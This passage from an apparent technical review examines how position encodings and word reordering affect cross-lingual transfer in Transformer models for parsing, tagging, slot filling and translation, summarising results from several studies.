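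| Transformer, no positions | 28.18 |

Hiding direction improved the average by 0.64 points, while replacing absolute positions with signed distances improved it by 2.17. Most of the advantage over a standard Transformer thus comes from encoding order better rather than from encoding less of it. The 0.64-point gain again combines opposite effects, since hiding direction lowered scores on languages close to English and generally raised them on distant ones.

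The parser's accuracy collapsed when its encoder received no position information. Without positions, the encoder gives both instances of *the* in "the cat chased the dog" the same vector, so the decoder has no basis for attaching one to *cat* and the other to *dog*.

### Keeping only the neighbouring words

Liu and colleagues limited word order differently, in models for tagging, named entity recognition and slot filling. Their order-reduced Transformer has no position encoding. Instead, each layer contains a convolution, which computes a word's new vector from a window of three words. In simplified form,

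cᵢ = W₋₁gᵢ₋₁ + W₀gᵢ + W₁gᵢ₊₁

where gᵢ is the vector that attention produces for word i and the three W matrices are learned. Because W₋₁ and W₁ can differ, the model can tell the previous word from the next one. It has direct information about order only within this small window, although stacking layers widens the window. The encoder with unsigned distances has nearly the opposite limits, since it receives distances up to ten words but no direction.

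All the Transformers in the comparison contain the same convolution, so the ordinary one differs from the order-reduced one only in having a position encoding. The table shows scores with frozen, aligned word vectors, averaged over two target languages for slot filling, three for entity recognition and 28 for tagging.

| Model trained on English | Slot filling, F1 | Entity recognition, F1 | Tagging, accuracy |
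|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 40.07 | 24.76 | 32.44% |
| Ordinary Transformer | 42.50 | 26.61 | 43.55% |
| Transformer with unsigned distances | 42.61 | 27.85 | 44.11% |
| Order-reduced Transformer | 46.19 | 30.67 | 53.10% |
| Ordinary Transformer, shuffled training data | 44.02 | 24.38 | 34.66% |

Removing the position encoding raised the transfer scores in all three tasks and changed the English scores by less than one point. Unsigned distances, which worked well for parsing, brought only small gains in these tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that typical distances between words also differ between languages, so a model can overfit to English distances.

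The order-reduced Transformer also improved two stronger transfer systems when it replaced their LSTM encoders. Slot-filling scores rose from 65.79 to 71.36 in Spanish and from 32.24 to 34.61 in Thai, and the average entity recognition score rose from 67.30 to 68.73. Replacing the LSTMs with an ordinary Transformer made little difference on average, so the gain did not come simply from switching to a Transformer.

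The team made ten shuffled copies of each English sentence, keeping the words of each name or slot together. Training on these copies helped slot filling but lowered tagging accuracy by about 9 points. Neighbouring words often show whether a word such as *question* is a noun or a verb, and shuffling removes that evidence. Shuffling also lowered the English scores, by 2.7 points in slot filling and about 6 in each of the other tasks. Liu and colleagues conclude that shuffling helps only when the benefit of relying less on order outweighs this general loss.

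When words could move at most two places, slot-filling scores were lower than with no shuffling, by 1.6 points in Spanish and 1.1 in Thai. When the limit was three places or more, scores rose in both languages. The team attributes this to slight shuffling producing another particular word order that, like the original, does not resemble that of the target languages.

### Too much order and too little

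The convolution lets researchers vary the amount of order information gradually. As Liu and colleagues widened the window, slot filling scores in the target languages fell. At a width of ten words, the order-reduced Transformer had lost its advantage and did about as well as the ordinary one, even though it still had no position encoding.

Removing all information about order was much more harmful. Besides the convolution, the model also gets information about order from a final layer that scores whole sequences of labels. The next table shows slot filling scores for models without a position encoding.

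| Other sources of order | Spanish F1 | Thai F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution and label-sequence layer | 66.84 | 25.53 |
| Convolution only | 61.76 | 22.44 |
| Label-sequence layer only | 58.27 | 20.35 |
| Neither | 39.65 | 13.52 |

The ordinary Transformer, which has a position encoding and both other sources of order information, scored 62.67 in Spanish and 22.33 in Thai. The best model therefore had less order information than the ordinary Transformer but more than either version with a single source. In any language, a model needs some local order information to find where the time begins and ends in a request like "set an alarm for 9 pm".

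The order-reduced model still depends on word order, but less than the ordinary Transformer does. In English slot filling, the order-reduced model's score fell from 94.50 to 87.87 when words in the test sentences could move by one place, while the ordinary Transformer's fell from 94.78 to 84.56.

The order-reduced Transformer's advantage also depends on how much labelled target-language data is available. With none, it beat the ordinary Transformer by about 4 points in Spanish and 3 in Thai, but its lead shrank as the team added labelled target-language examples to the training data. An ordinary Transformer can learn the target language's word order from such examples, which fits the theoretical argument that adapting to a cue is better than discarding it.

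### Freezing the position vectors of mBERT

Removing the position vectors from a pre-trained model such as mBERT would disrupt what it has learned, so Liu and colleagues froze them instead and fine-tuned the rest of the model on English. Average tagging accuracy over thirty target languages rose from 75.12% to 75.97%. Entity recognition rose from 73.65 to 74.28 and slot filling from 39.93 to 41.42, with almost no change in English.

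Keeping the position vectors fixed is a mild restriction, because fine-tuning can still change the weights Q and K that attention multiplies them by. The model can therefore still learn a preference for English order.

Liu and colleagues speculate that mBERT's position vectors are "order-agnostic" because they were trained on 104 languages. But mBERT still depends on word order. In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026) hid one word in each test sentence and scrambled the rest, and mBERT and XLM-R recovered almost none of the hidden words in any of the five languages tested. At most, the vectors may be less tied to the order of any one language than vectors fine-tuned on English.

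### Whether the gains follow word-order distance

If these methods work by reducing reliance on English word order, they should help most for languages whose order differs most from English. The parsing results fit this prediction, but the largest gains in tagging do not. With aligned word vectors, removing the position encoding raised tagging accuracy by an average of 11.5 points for the 21 languages at a distance of 0.17 or less from English. The average gain was only 0.8 points for Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Hindi, the four furthest languages in that test. Accuracy fell from 25.77% to 22.29% for Arabic and from 21.82% to 19.02% for Korean. Across all 28 target languages, the correlation between distance and gain is −0.59, whereas the prediction implies a positive correlation.

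Liu and colleagues suggest that languages close to English benefit more because the model still uses neighbouring words, whose order is more similar in those languages. This can explain why the order-reduced model does well on them, but not why the ordinary Transformer does so much worse, since it has the same convolution and even more information about order. On Dutch, for example, the ordinary Transformer scores 48.69% and the order-reduced model 63.30%.

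Part of the gain probably has another cause. Absolute position vectors are added to the frozen word vectors, so they may weaken the alignment between languages. A model without them receives the aligned vectors unchanged. Poor alignment could also explain the small gains in distant languages, since no encoder can make much use of word vectors that do not match the English ones. Both explanations are untested, but either could produce the observed pattern without any difference in word order.

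The results fit the prediction better when frozen mBERT vectors replaced the aligned word vectors. The order-reduced Transformer then gained 2.8 points on the six most distant languages and 1.9 on the other 24. Gains were also larger for verbs than for nouns, and verb position is one of the main differences between languages.

Freezing mBERT's position vectors gives less consistent results. Arabic rose from 27.68% to 36.94%, more than a third of the total gain over thirty languages. Without Arabic, the average gain falls from 0.85 points to 0.56. Japanese rose by only 0.11 points and Hindi fell by 0.82, although they are the two languages furthest from English in word order. Liu and colleagues attribute the Arabic result to its word order, but such an isolated jump could have a cause specific to Arabic.

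### Relative encodings in multilingual pre-training

The experiments so far gave the model words that were already aligned, either through separate word vectors or through mBERT's pre-training. Changing the position encoding during pre-training can also affect whether the model learns to align the two languages. Dufter and Schütze had proposed relative encodings as a remedy when one language reverses the order of the other. In *The Impact of Positional Encodings on Multilingual Compression*, Ravishankar and Søgaard (2021) tested relative encodings on less extreme differences in order and found that they made alignment worse.

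They trained very small BERT models on English and a Fake-English copy with new symbols. A statistical model reordered the copy to imitate the word order of Arabic, Basque, Finnish, French, German, Hindi or Swedish. They trained 252 models in total, covering seven word orders, six position encodings and two collections of text, with three repetitions of each combination. The cross-lingual score is the one Dufter and Schütze used, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The results for Wikipedia text are averages over the seven word orders, and lower perplexity is better.

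| Position encoding | Perplexity | Cross-lingual score |
|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal (fixed waves) | 66.7 | 69.0 |
| Learned absolute | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| Absolute, processed separately from words | 61.4 | 48.1 |
| Relative, processed separately from words | 59.8 | 53.9 |
| Relative, added to keys | 56.0 | 53.1 |
| Relative, added to keys and queries | 55.3 | 54.6 |

The relative encodings gave better predictions within the text but weaker links between the languages. The amount of weakening depended on the imitated word order. With Swedish order, the score fell from 77 for sinusoidal encoding to 68 for relative encoding added to keys. With Basque order, it fell from 70 to 36. Distance from English alone does not explain the differences, because with Hindi order the score fell only from 61 to 52.

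Ravishankar and Søgaard attribute the success of sinusoidal encodings to a regular structure in their vectors. Each pair of entries in the vector for position t is a sine and a cosine, sin(ωt) and cos(ωt), with a fixed frequency ω. Moving k places along gives

sin(ω(t + k)) = cos(ωk) sin(ωt) + sin(ωk) cos(ωt)

cos(ω(t + k)) = cos(ωk) cos(ωt) − sin(ωk) sin(ωt)

The multipliers depend on k but not on t, so a single matrix represents "k places to the right" anywhere in a sentence. In models trained on two languages, learned absolute vectors came closer to this structure than in models trained on one. The absolute encoding that keeps positions separate from words did not come as close.

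This does not explain why relative encodings do badly, since they provide the distance between words directly. The researchers speculate that having separate terms for each distance leaves less training signal for matching the two vocabularies.

They also pre-trained full-sized BERT models on English, German and Hindi and fine-tuned them on English inference. The absolute encoding that processes positions separately gave the best English score but transferred worse to German and, to a lesser extent, Hindi. This test did not include relative encodings, so the evidence against them comes only from the very small models.

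These results are consistent with the parsing experiments. Ahmad and colleagues fixed the alignment between languages before training, so their encoder only had to learn how words combine. In joint pre-training, the model must also learn which words correspond, and shared positions can help with that. A position encoding that suits one of these tasks may therefore be unsuitable for the other.

### Models trained without positions

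Languages with flexible word order may need less position information. *A Morphology-Based Investigation of Positional Encodings* (Ghosh, Vashishth and colleagues, 2024) found support for this across 22 languages. Setting the position encodings of trained models to zero before fine-tuning had less effect for languages with complex word forms, which often have freer word order.

Tatariya, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2025), in *On the Interplay between Positional Encodings, Morphological Complexity, and Word Order Flexibility*, point out that such models had already learned from positions during pre-training. They instead trained 21 models from scratch, three for each of seven languages, with absolute, relative or no position encodings. They found no clear link between how much position encodings helped and either the complexity of a language's word forms or the flexibility of its word order.

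The task mattered more than the language. In topic classification, models without position encodings scored fairly close to the others. In parsing they did far worse, even in Basque, where flexible word order might have made positions less important but LAS was still about 40 points lower than with relative encodings. In most languages they also did no better than guessing at detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Tatariya and colleagues trained and tested each model in one language, so they did not measure transfer, but their results show that a free-order target language is no reason to remove positions from a parser. They acknowledge that their settings may have favoured models with position encodings.

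### Zero-shot translation

In translation, a language pair is "zero-shot" if the model has seen no translated sentences for it. For example, a model trained to translate Dutch to English and English to German might then have to translate Dutch directly into German. An encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation, so the decoder must produce German from Dutch input, which it has previously turned only into English.

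In *Improving Zero-Shot Translation by Disentangling Positional Information*, Liu, Niehues and colleagues (2020) argue that the encoder's output follows the source order too closely. For "a big cat", the encoder's first, second and third output vectors mostly represent *a*, *big* and *cat*. Spanish puts the adjective last in *un gato grande*, so the same meaning produces a different sequence of vectors even if the two languages' word vectors match perfectly.

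The main cause, they propose, is the residual connection, which adds each word's incoming vector to the result of attention:

hᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x)ᵢ

A residual connection adds a layer's input at position i, xᵢ, to the layer's output at the same position. This ties output i to input word i in every layer. In one experiment, researchers removed xᵢ from this sum in one middle layer of the encoder, so the model was free to arrange the information differently. The input still had ordinary position encodings. The researchers measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

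| Training data | Ordinary model | One connection removed | Translation through English |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT, 3 languages and English | 10.8 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| Europarl, same sentences in all languages | 11.3 | 26.1 | 25.9 |
| Europarl, different sentences for each language | 8.2 | 26.7 | 27.1 |
| Europarl, full data | 17.5 | 27.5 | 28.4 |
| PMIndia, 9 Indian languages and English | 0.8 | 2.3 | 22.1 |

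Quality on the language pairs seen in training changed by at most one point. The change made the encoder's output less tied to word position. In the IWSLT model, a simple classifier could recover a word's position from that output 93.3% of the time before the change and 51.4% after it. Removing the connection in the first layer instead lowered zero-shot quality by 2.8 points, so the encoder seems to need accurate positions before it can rearrange anything.

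These gains are much larger than those in tagging or parsing, but they may have little to do with differences in word order. The ordinary model often produced English when asked to translate into another language. In training, every non-English sentence had an English translation, so the model could learn that non-English input leads to English output. *On the Shortcut Learning in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2024) attributes the gains to breaking this shortcut, because the change makes the model depend less on the marker for the source language.

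The results for related languages support this explanation. Scores for Romance pairs rose by 22.9 points when all Europarl languages had the same sentences, compared with 14.8 for all zero-shot pairs. With different sentences for each language, the gains were 18.8 and 18.5. If the method worked by correcting differences in word order, it should have helped Romance pairs less, because their word orders are already similar. Avoiding English output would help them as much as any other pairs.

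Variational dropout, a form of regularisation that randomly hides the same parts of every word's vector, also raised the score with different sentences from 8.2 to 25.1. Liu, Niehues and colleagues expected it to reduce reliance on word order, but it could equally reduce reliance on other patterns learned from the training pairs. For the Indian languages, removing the connection worked only when combined with this dropout, and the two together gave 14.3.

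The change did not make the encoder fully language-neutral either. In the IWSLT model, a classifier could still identify the source language from a single vector 87.6% of the time, down from 95.9%. *Languages Transferred Within the Encoder* (2024) found that translation models already move the sentence towards the target language inside the encoder, which is evidence against a shared, neutral representation.

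### Rotary encodings and large models

Most current language models use rotary position encoding, which *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026) describes as the default. It rotates the query and key vectors, q and k, which attention compares to decide how much one word draws on another. The angle of rotation depends on the word's position. If Rₘ is the rotation for position m, the score for words at positions m and n is

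(Rₘq)ᵀ(Rₙk) = qᵀRₙ₋ₘk

The score depends on the signed difference n − m, so a rotary encoding keeps both distance and direction. It is closer to the signed relative encoding in the parsing experiments than to the unsigned one.

A generative model can still learn word order without position encodings, because it blocks attention to later words. According to *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025), it can recover exact positions from this restriction alone. It learns to do so more slowly, and in a test on 16 billion tokens its predictions stayed worse throughout training than those of a model with rotary position encodings. Results from encoders without position encodings, such as the collapse in parsing, therefore do not directly apply to generative models.

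Few studies, even from 2025 and 2026, directly test whether using rotary position encodings, or none, changes transfer between languages with different word orders. *Rethinking what Matters* (2025) compared XLM-R, an encoder with absolute positions, with two larger rotary models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. In cross-lingual tagging, XLM-R scored 62.0, Llama 38.8 and Gemma 49.1, but in cross-lingual inference all three scored between 54 and 57. These models differ in many ways besides position encoding. For example, XLM-R uses the words on both sides of the word it is labeling, while Llama and Gemma use only the earlier ones, which could explain why they do worse in tagging but not in inference.

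Other recent studies examine preferences for certain orders or positions. In *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages*, Arzt, Hanbury and Blevins (2026) trained GPT-2-style models on 192 artificial languages. Languages that put dependents before heads were easier for these models to predict. For models trained on large amounts of natural text, subject-verb-object languages were easiest. Because the architectures were similar, Arzt and colleagues attribute the preference in natural languages to the amount and quality of the data. *Beyond Early-Token Bias* (2025) found no sign that the placement of relevant text in a prompt makes Qwen2.5 or Llama favour a particular word order. In Hindi, Llama used subject-object-verb order in about 88% of cases regardless of where that text was placed.

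A shortcut based on position can transfer between languages in a fairly recent model. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B to find relevant documents, using only English examples. Versions trained with the useful passage near the beginning, middle or end of a document favoured the same position in Arabic, Chinese, French, Japanese, Korean and Russian. When the training positions varied evenly, the model had little preference in any language, so varying the data reduced the bias without a change to the position encoding. The study tested the position of a passage in a document, not the order of words in a sentence.

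## Experiments that reorder the training or test sentences

A model that ignores word order avoids errors caused by the target language's different order, but it also loses a useful cue. The alternative is to keep the cue and make the two languages' word orders match, by rearranging either the source sentences before training or the target sentences before the model analyses them.

*Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer through Subtree-Aware Word Reordering* (Arviv, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) uses the example "She put the book on the table". In a language like Hindi, the verb comes last and adpositions follow their nouns, so the English words would be ordered "She the book the table on put".

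With a dependency tree, a program can reorder a sentence by moving each phrase as a unit, which keeps every link between words. Random shuffling breaks phrases apart. In Chai and colleagues' experiments with altered English, breaking phrases apart harmed cross-lingual transfer more than reordering them did.

### Giving source sentences the target's order

Wang and Eisner (2017), in *The Galactic Dependencies Treebanks*, applied the word order of one real language to the trees of another. From each of 37 treebanks, they learned how the language orders the dependents of verbs and of nouns. English with Hindi verb order could give "She the book on the table put". Using Hindi noun order as well would also move *on* behind *table*. For a head x, their model gives each order π of the head and its dependents the probability

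p(π | x) = exp( Σᵢ﹤ⱼ θ · f(π, i, j) ) / Z(x)

Here f lists the features of the items at positions i and j, such as "object before verb". The weights θ come from the language that supplies the order, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *She*, *put*, *the book* and *on the table* have 24 possible orders, and the program draws one at random with these probabilities.

Mixing the languages in this way produced a collection of 53,428 treebanks, including the real ones. Wang and Eisner looked for the best single source language for each of 17 target treebanks, using a parser that received only word classes. They chose either from ten real languages or from a pool of 1,210 that also included mixtures of those ten. When they used 100 annotated target sentences to choose, the larger pool raised the average UAS from 62.8 to 65.1. The score for Hungarian rose from 56.7 to 66.2, while the score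 for Polish fell from 75.7 to 73.1. When they had only the word classes of the target sentences, the average rose from 61.3 to 62.5, a difference that could be due to chance. In their development experiments, the full pool nearly always contained a synthetic language that beat every real one, but they picked a better one only about 60% of the time.

A year later, Wang and Eisner (2018), in *Synthetic Data Made to Order*, adjusted θ for one target language at a time instead of searching a pool. This requires target sentences with word classes, but no trees. The method compares how often one word class follows another in the rearranged source text and in the target text. The main quantity to reduce is

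KL(p‖q) = Σ c(st) · [log p(t | s) − log q(t | s)]

where c(st) is the expected number of times class t follows class s in a rearranged sentence, and p and q are the probabilities of t after s in the rearranged source and in the target. The full objective also includes the divergence in the other direction.

In the example, moving the verb to the end and *on* behind *table* puts an adposition directly before a verb, as Hindi often does. But some pairs are ambiguous, such as a noun before an adposition, which appears in both the original sentence ("book on") and the reordered one ("table on"). The method uses the same θ for the whole treebank because a wrong rule that happens to produce the right pairs in one sentence should produce wrong ones elsewhere.

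Reordering raised the average UAS from 48.6 to 50.4 over 337 language pairs. In the 376 pairs used for development, it raised UAS by 1.3 points when the languages came from different families and lowered it by 1.1 when they came from the same one. Wang and Eisner also tried an ideal case, learning θ from the target's own treebank, which raised the development average by 7.5 points, compared with 1.0 for the practical method. The practical method's counts of word classes therefore capture only a small part of the possible gain from knowing the target's order. They cannot even distinguish subject-verb-object from object-verb-subject order, since both give noun, verb, noun.

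Rasooli and Collins (2019), in *Low-Resource Syntactic Transfer with Unsupervised Source Reordering*, estimated the target language's word order from translations of the Bible. They aligned the words of each translation with those of the source languages and copied the source parses across to get rough trees in the target language. For each of 19 grammatical relations, they checked whether more than 75% of the dependents were on the same side of their heads. If the target had such a preference and the source did not share it, they moved source dependents to the target's preferred side where necessary.

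For Hindi, this rule would turn the example into "She the book on the table put". *On* would stay before *table*, because the link between an adposition and its noun is not one of the 19 relations. Rasooli and Collins also trained a classifier to choose a side for each individual link. It left more links unchanged and generally did worse than the simple rule, which they attribute to errors in the word alignments.

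They tested both versions on 68 treebanks in 38 languages, training on many source languages at once. Reordering slightly lowered accuracy for European targets, so they combined the two reordered parsers with the ordinary one and gave the ordinary parser more weight for those targets. The combination raised UAS by an average of 0.9 points overall and 3.3 points on 16 treebanks they classed as non-European. UAS on Basque, one of these, rose from 44.9 to 53.7.

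The combination also favours links that run in the target's usual direction, so part of its gain may not come from reordered training data. For Chinese, though, the rule-based parser alone scored 47.3, compared with 40.6 for the ordinary parser and 47.0 for the combination. These gains are more impressive because the ordinary parser had already seen the rough target trees. Neither Rasooli and Collins nor Wang and Eisner included an order-reduced encoder for comparison.

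### Ordering every part of a phrase

Arviv and colleagues estimate the order of every pair of items within a phrase. This covers the order of dependents on the same side of their head, which choosing only a side for each dependent would leave open. They use a target-language treebank to calculate how often an item with one grammatical label comes before an item with another, given the label of the phrase's head. If an order occurs more than 50% of the time, it becomes a rule.

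For a language like Hindi, the rules place the subject, object and oblique before the verb, and the noun before its adposition. A constraint solver, a program that searches for an arrangement satisfying a set of rules, reorders the whole clause first, turning "She put the book on the table" into "She the book on the table put". It then reorders the smaller phrases, which gives "She the book the table on put". If the rules for a phrase contradict each other, the phrase keeps its English order.

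The team fine-tuned XLM-R large to parse nine target languages, training it on English, reordered English, or both. The table gives the labeled attachment scores (LAS).

| Target language | English | Reordered English | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 80.6 | 77.1 | 80.7 |
| French | 79.2 | 76.3 | 79.4 |
| Arabic | 52.3 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| Persian | 52.3 | 40.1 | 52.7 |
| Korean | 46.9 | 49.2 | 49.2 |
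| Thai | 54.5 | 57.7 | 58.0 |
| Hindi | 49.8 | 50.9 | 53.9 |
| Average of all nine | 59.1 | 57.3 | 60.4 |

Training on the reordered text alone lowered the average by 1.8 points, while training on both the original and reordered text raised it by 1.3. Doubling the number of sentences does not by itself explain this gain, because the average fell to 58.0 when the team instead added copies reordered by Rasooli and Collins's rule.

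They also tested two tasks other than syntactic parsing. In task-oriented semantic parsing, the model turns a command into a formal description of the user's intent and its details. With XLM-R as the encoder, training on both versions raised the share of exactly correct answers from 36.9% to 42.9% in Hindi, from 13.5% to 17.9% in Thai, and from 52.9% to 59.0% in French. A better match in word order cannot easily explain the French gain, because French and English order words similarly. Seeing varied orders may make a model more robust even when the particular order is not important.

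In relation classification, the model decides how two entities in a sentence are related, for example as employer and employee. F1 rose from 40.3 to 50.0 in Korean, from 62.7 to 68.1 in Russian, and by about 2.5 points each in Hindi and Telugu. Reordered text alone lowered the scores for Hindi and Telugu.

### Giving target sentences the source's order

Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Word Reordering for Zero-shot Cross-lingual Structured Prediction*, instead reordered the target sentence to match English. Their model receives the target words as an unordered collection and predicts the order they would have in an English sentence. In the Hindi example, it would receive the equivalents of *she*, *book*, *table*, *on* and *put*, and should arrange them as "She put book on table", without articles because Hindi has none.

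The reordering module learns to restore the order of English sentences from their unordered words. It therefore needs no target-language sentences for training, but the method does need word vectors that match across languages and, for parsing, the word classes of the target sentence. The best version of the module restored 68.9% of English development sentences exactly.

The simplest way to use the module is to rearrange the sentence and then parse it, but any mistakes in the first step carry over to the second. The final model performs both tasks at once, without writing out a new sentence. It is a Transformer without position encodings, in which some attention layers learn to connect words that would be neighbours in English. In one version, the training loss for words i and j is

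(Aᵢⱼ − ½Pᵢⱼ)²

where A is the attention weight and P is the probability that the words are neighbours, as predicted by a separate model trained on much more text. The factor of ½ reflects the fact that most words have two neighbours. The model also numbers repeated words, so that two instances of *the* get different vectors.

The table compares the LAS of parsers trained on English with aligned word vectors.

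| Parser | English | Hindi | Japanese | Average of 30 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions | 89.1 | 23.0 | 9.9 | 50.8 |
| Unsigned distances | 88.5 | 26.5 | 10.5 | 51.9 |
| Reordering, then parsing | 88.5 | 28.4 | 11.9 | 52.2 |
| Reordering within the model | 88.2 | 28.7 | 12.0 | 52.5 |

Reordering within the model improved parsing by 1.7 points over the parser with absolute positions, but by only 0.6 over the order-reduced parser. In part-of-speech tagging, the gain over the order-reduced model was larger, from 44.6% to 47.7%. With mBERT's vectors, reordering within the model outperformed ordinary mBERT by 0.7 points in parsing and 0.9 in tagging.

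These gains are weak evidence on whether adapting to a target language's word order is better than ignoring it. With separate word vectors, the final model gives essentially the same result for a Hindi sentence in any order. It replaces the actual order with a guess at the English one, so, like any other order-blind model, it has trouble telling "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

### Learning the target's order without moving words

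In *Implicit Word Reordering with Knowledge Distillation for Cross-Lingual Dependency Parsing*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) left the English sentences intact and gave the parser the extra task of reproducing the predictions of another model that learns the target language's word order. This technique is called knowledge distillation, with the parser as the "student" and the other model as the "teacher".

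The method has three steps:

1. An English-trained parser guesses the head of each word in target sentences that have word-class labels. The guesses provide examples of dependents standing before or after their heads.
2. The teacher learns to predict these directions from the word classes alone, without seeing their order.
3. The student learns to parse English from the usual labels, while also learning to match the direction the teacher predicts for each link.

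With a Hindi teacher, the student still reads "She put the book on the table". It must link *book* to *put* as usual, but also predict that the object belongs before its verb. The training loss is

L = L_edge + L_label + 0.001 · L_order

where the three terms measure errors in the heads, the relations and the match with the teacher. With a French teacher, the predicted share of English pronoun objects that come before their verb rose from 14% to 93%, close to the 91% in French.

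Li and colleagues trained several mBERT parsers on English and tested them on 31 languages, including English. The last column gives the average for the three languages furthest from English in word order.

| Parser | Average UAS | Average LAS | UAS on Korean, Hindi and Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mBERT | 72.9 | 60.5 | 37.1 |
| Frozen position vectors | 72.9 | 60.7 | 38.2 |
| Arviv and colleagues' reordering | 73.0 | 61.3 | 38.4 |
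| Extra task with English order | 73.4 | 60.8 | 36.6 |
| Extra task with target order | 74.1 | 61.7 | 39.9 |

Training the model to predict the target language's word order raised UAS by 1.2 points over both ordinary mBERT and the version with frozen position vectors. Some of this gain may come from having any extra task, since predicting English order, which uses no information about the target, raised UAS by 0.5 points. But predicting English order did not help with the three distant languages, while predicting the target's order raised their average by 2.8 points. This is good evidence that the information about the target matters.

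The gains are less consistent across individual languages. The correlation between how much the method reduced a language's word-order distance from English and how much its LAS improved was 0.43. Li and colleagues call this strong, but it is moderate at best. UAS fell by 2.1 points for Romanian and 1.2 for Latin.

Results for explicit reordering also depend on the parser. In Li and colleagues' comparison, Arviv's method raised UAS by 9.3 points on Arabic, where Arviv and colleagues had found a small loss, and lowered it by 8.5 points on Bulgarian. Arviv and colleagues also saw losses on languages close to English when they trained on reordered text alone.

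### Small effects and simple rules

Matching the word order of the training text to that of the target language does not always help. In *Zero-shot Reading Comprehension by Cross-lingual Transfer Learning with Multi-lingual Language Representation Model*, Hsu, Liu and Lee (2019) fine-tuned mBERT to read a question and find its answer in a passage. They rearranged the English training text into the five other possible orders of subject, verb and object, then tested the model on Korean, Chinese and English.

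Subject-object-verb order, the usual order in Korean, did not clearly improve results on Korean. F1 rose from 69.3 to 70.4, but the share of exactly correct answers fell from 49.2% to 47.6%. Object-subject-verb order, which is not the usual order in Korean, gave a slightly higher F1 of 70.7.

The two verb-final versions beat the three other rearranged versions by an average of 4.1 points of F1 on Korean. But they also beat them by 3.7 points on Chinese, which normally puts the verb before the object, so a match with the target's word order cannot explain most of the advantage on Korean. Hsu and colleagues suggest that mBERT may already even out some differences in word order. The task may also matter, because a model can often find an answer by matching words in the question and the passage.

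A very simple change worked better for voice commands. In *Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding for English-Hindi*, Gaspers and Do trained mBERT models on about 405,000 English commands from a commercial system and tested them on about 52,000 Hindi commands. English commands often start with a verb, as in "play madonna". Gaspers and Do moved any words before the first labelled slot to the end, which gives "madonna play". The reordering requires no Hindi data, only the knowledge that Hindi puts the verb last.

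The change increased slot-filling F1 by an average of 15.5% relative to ordinary training, with gains in all six areas tested, from music to weather. Accuracy in recognising the user's intent rose by only 1.2%, which makes sense because intent depends less on exact word positions. Gaspers and Do published only relative changes, so these figures cannot be compared with the point gains in other studies.

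Gaspers and Do also tried reordering the commands with a syntactic parser and hand-written rules. This lowered slot-filling F1 by an average of 9.2%, mainly because of a 63% drop for weather commands. Without weather commands, F1 rose by an average of 1.6%. Gaspers and Do blame the parser, which was trained on written news, where sentences are longer and rarely begin with a verb. They expect a parser trained on spoken commands to do better.

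### Unnatural sentences, parsing errors and target data

One objection to reordering is that a pre-trained model has learned English in its normal order, so it may represent reordered English badly. Arviv and colleagues accept this objection and recommend training on both the original and the reordered sentences, which their results support. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by not moving any words.

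Most of these methods need a tree for every source sentence, so parser errors are another concern. Arviv and colleagues had to parse their commands and relation-classification sentences automatically and still found gains, so the trees don't have to be perfect. Parser errors are a bigger risk for Li and colleagues' method, which begins by applying an English-trained parser to the target language. Ordinary mBERT finds only 41.4% of heads correctly in Hindi. The method may work despite such errors because a wrong head can still be on the correct side of the word.

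The most serious objection is that reordering requires information about the target language's word order. Arviv and colleagues get it from a treebank in that language, and they acknowledge that their parsing results are therefore not directly comparable with ordinary zero-shot transfer. Anyone with such a treebank could also train a parser on it directly. Rasooli and Collins found that transfer was better than direct training for very small treebanks, such as one of 153 sentences for Latvian, but most of the treebanks Arviv and colleagues used are far larger. The argument for using a treebank is stronger for other tasks, such as interpreting commands, because more than 100 languages have a treebank and far fewer have labelled commands. Arviv and colleagues used some treebanks with as few as 1,000 sentences. For languages without a treebank, they suggest estimating the ordering rules from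 the Bible, as Rasooli and Collins did, but they did not test this.

Word classes take less work to annotate than trees, but Li and colleagues assumed correct, manually checked classes for the target language in their main results. With automatic classes, the gain over ordinary mBERT fell from 1.2 points of UAS to 0.5, the same gain as the extra task gave with English order. Wang and Eisner made the same assumption in 2018 and called it unrealistic for languages with few resources.

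A single set of rules also suits some languages better than others. If an order occurs in 51% of cases, Arviv's method applies it every time, which is another reason to keep the original sentences in the training data. *Leveraging Newswire Treebanks for Parsing Conversational Data with Argument Scrambling* (2019) instead generates all theoretically possible orders of a verb and its arguments, then uses a language model to help limit the number of sentences. *PAD* (2025), which generates Korean training data from English by aligning phrases, treats flexible word order as an advantage because more arrangements are usable.

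### Generative models

No one seems to have reordered training data to improve transfer in a large generative model yet, even in 2025 and 2026. The closest work is Arviv and colleagues' test with mT5, a multilingual model that reads text with an encoder and generates its answer with a decoder. Training it on both the original and the reordered English commands raised exact matches from 22.7% to 27.7% in Hindi and from 31.2% to 33.6% in Thai. Scores in French, Spanish and German changed by less than one point, as the word-order explanation predicts.

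The benefit of reordering shrank when Arviv and colleagues also trained mT5 on labelled Hindi commands, to 3.1 points with 100 examples and 1.5 with 500. They emphasise that some benefit remained and conclude that the model does not adapt easily to a new word order. The decline also suggests that labelled examples can teach much of what reordering provides.

Today's large models might put a target sentence into source order themselves, as Ji's module does, but perhaps not reliably. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) reports that even powerful models often fail to restore the correct order of scrambled Chinese expressions. This is only indirect evidence, because the task involves reordering the characters of a fixed expression rather than the words of a sentence.

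## Tests with reordered sentences: when ignoring order is the shortcut

A model that relies too heavily on English word order can fail on Hindi, but it still has to use order enough to interpret English correctly. "The doctor visited the actor" and "The actor visited the doctor" contain the same words, yet the first can be true while the second is false. A model that decides whether one sentence follows from another by counting shared words will get this pair wrong.

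### Counting shared words

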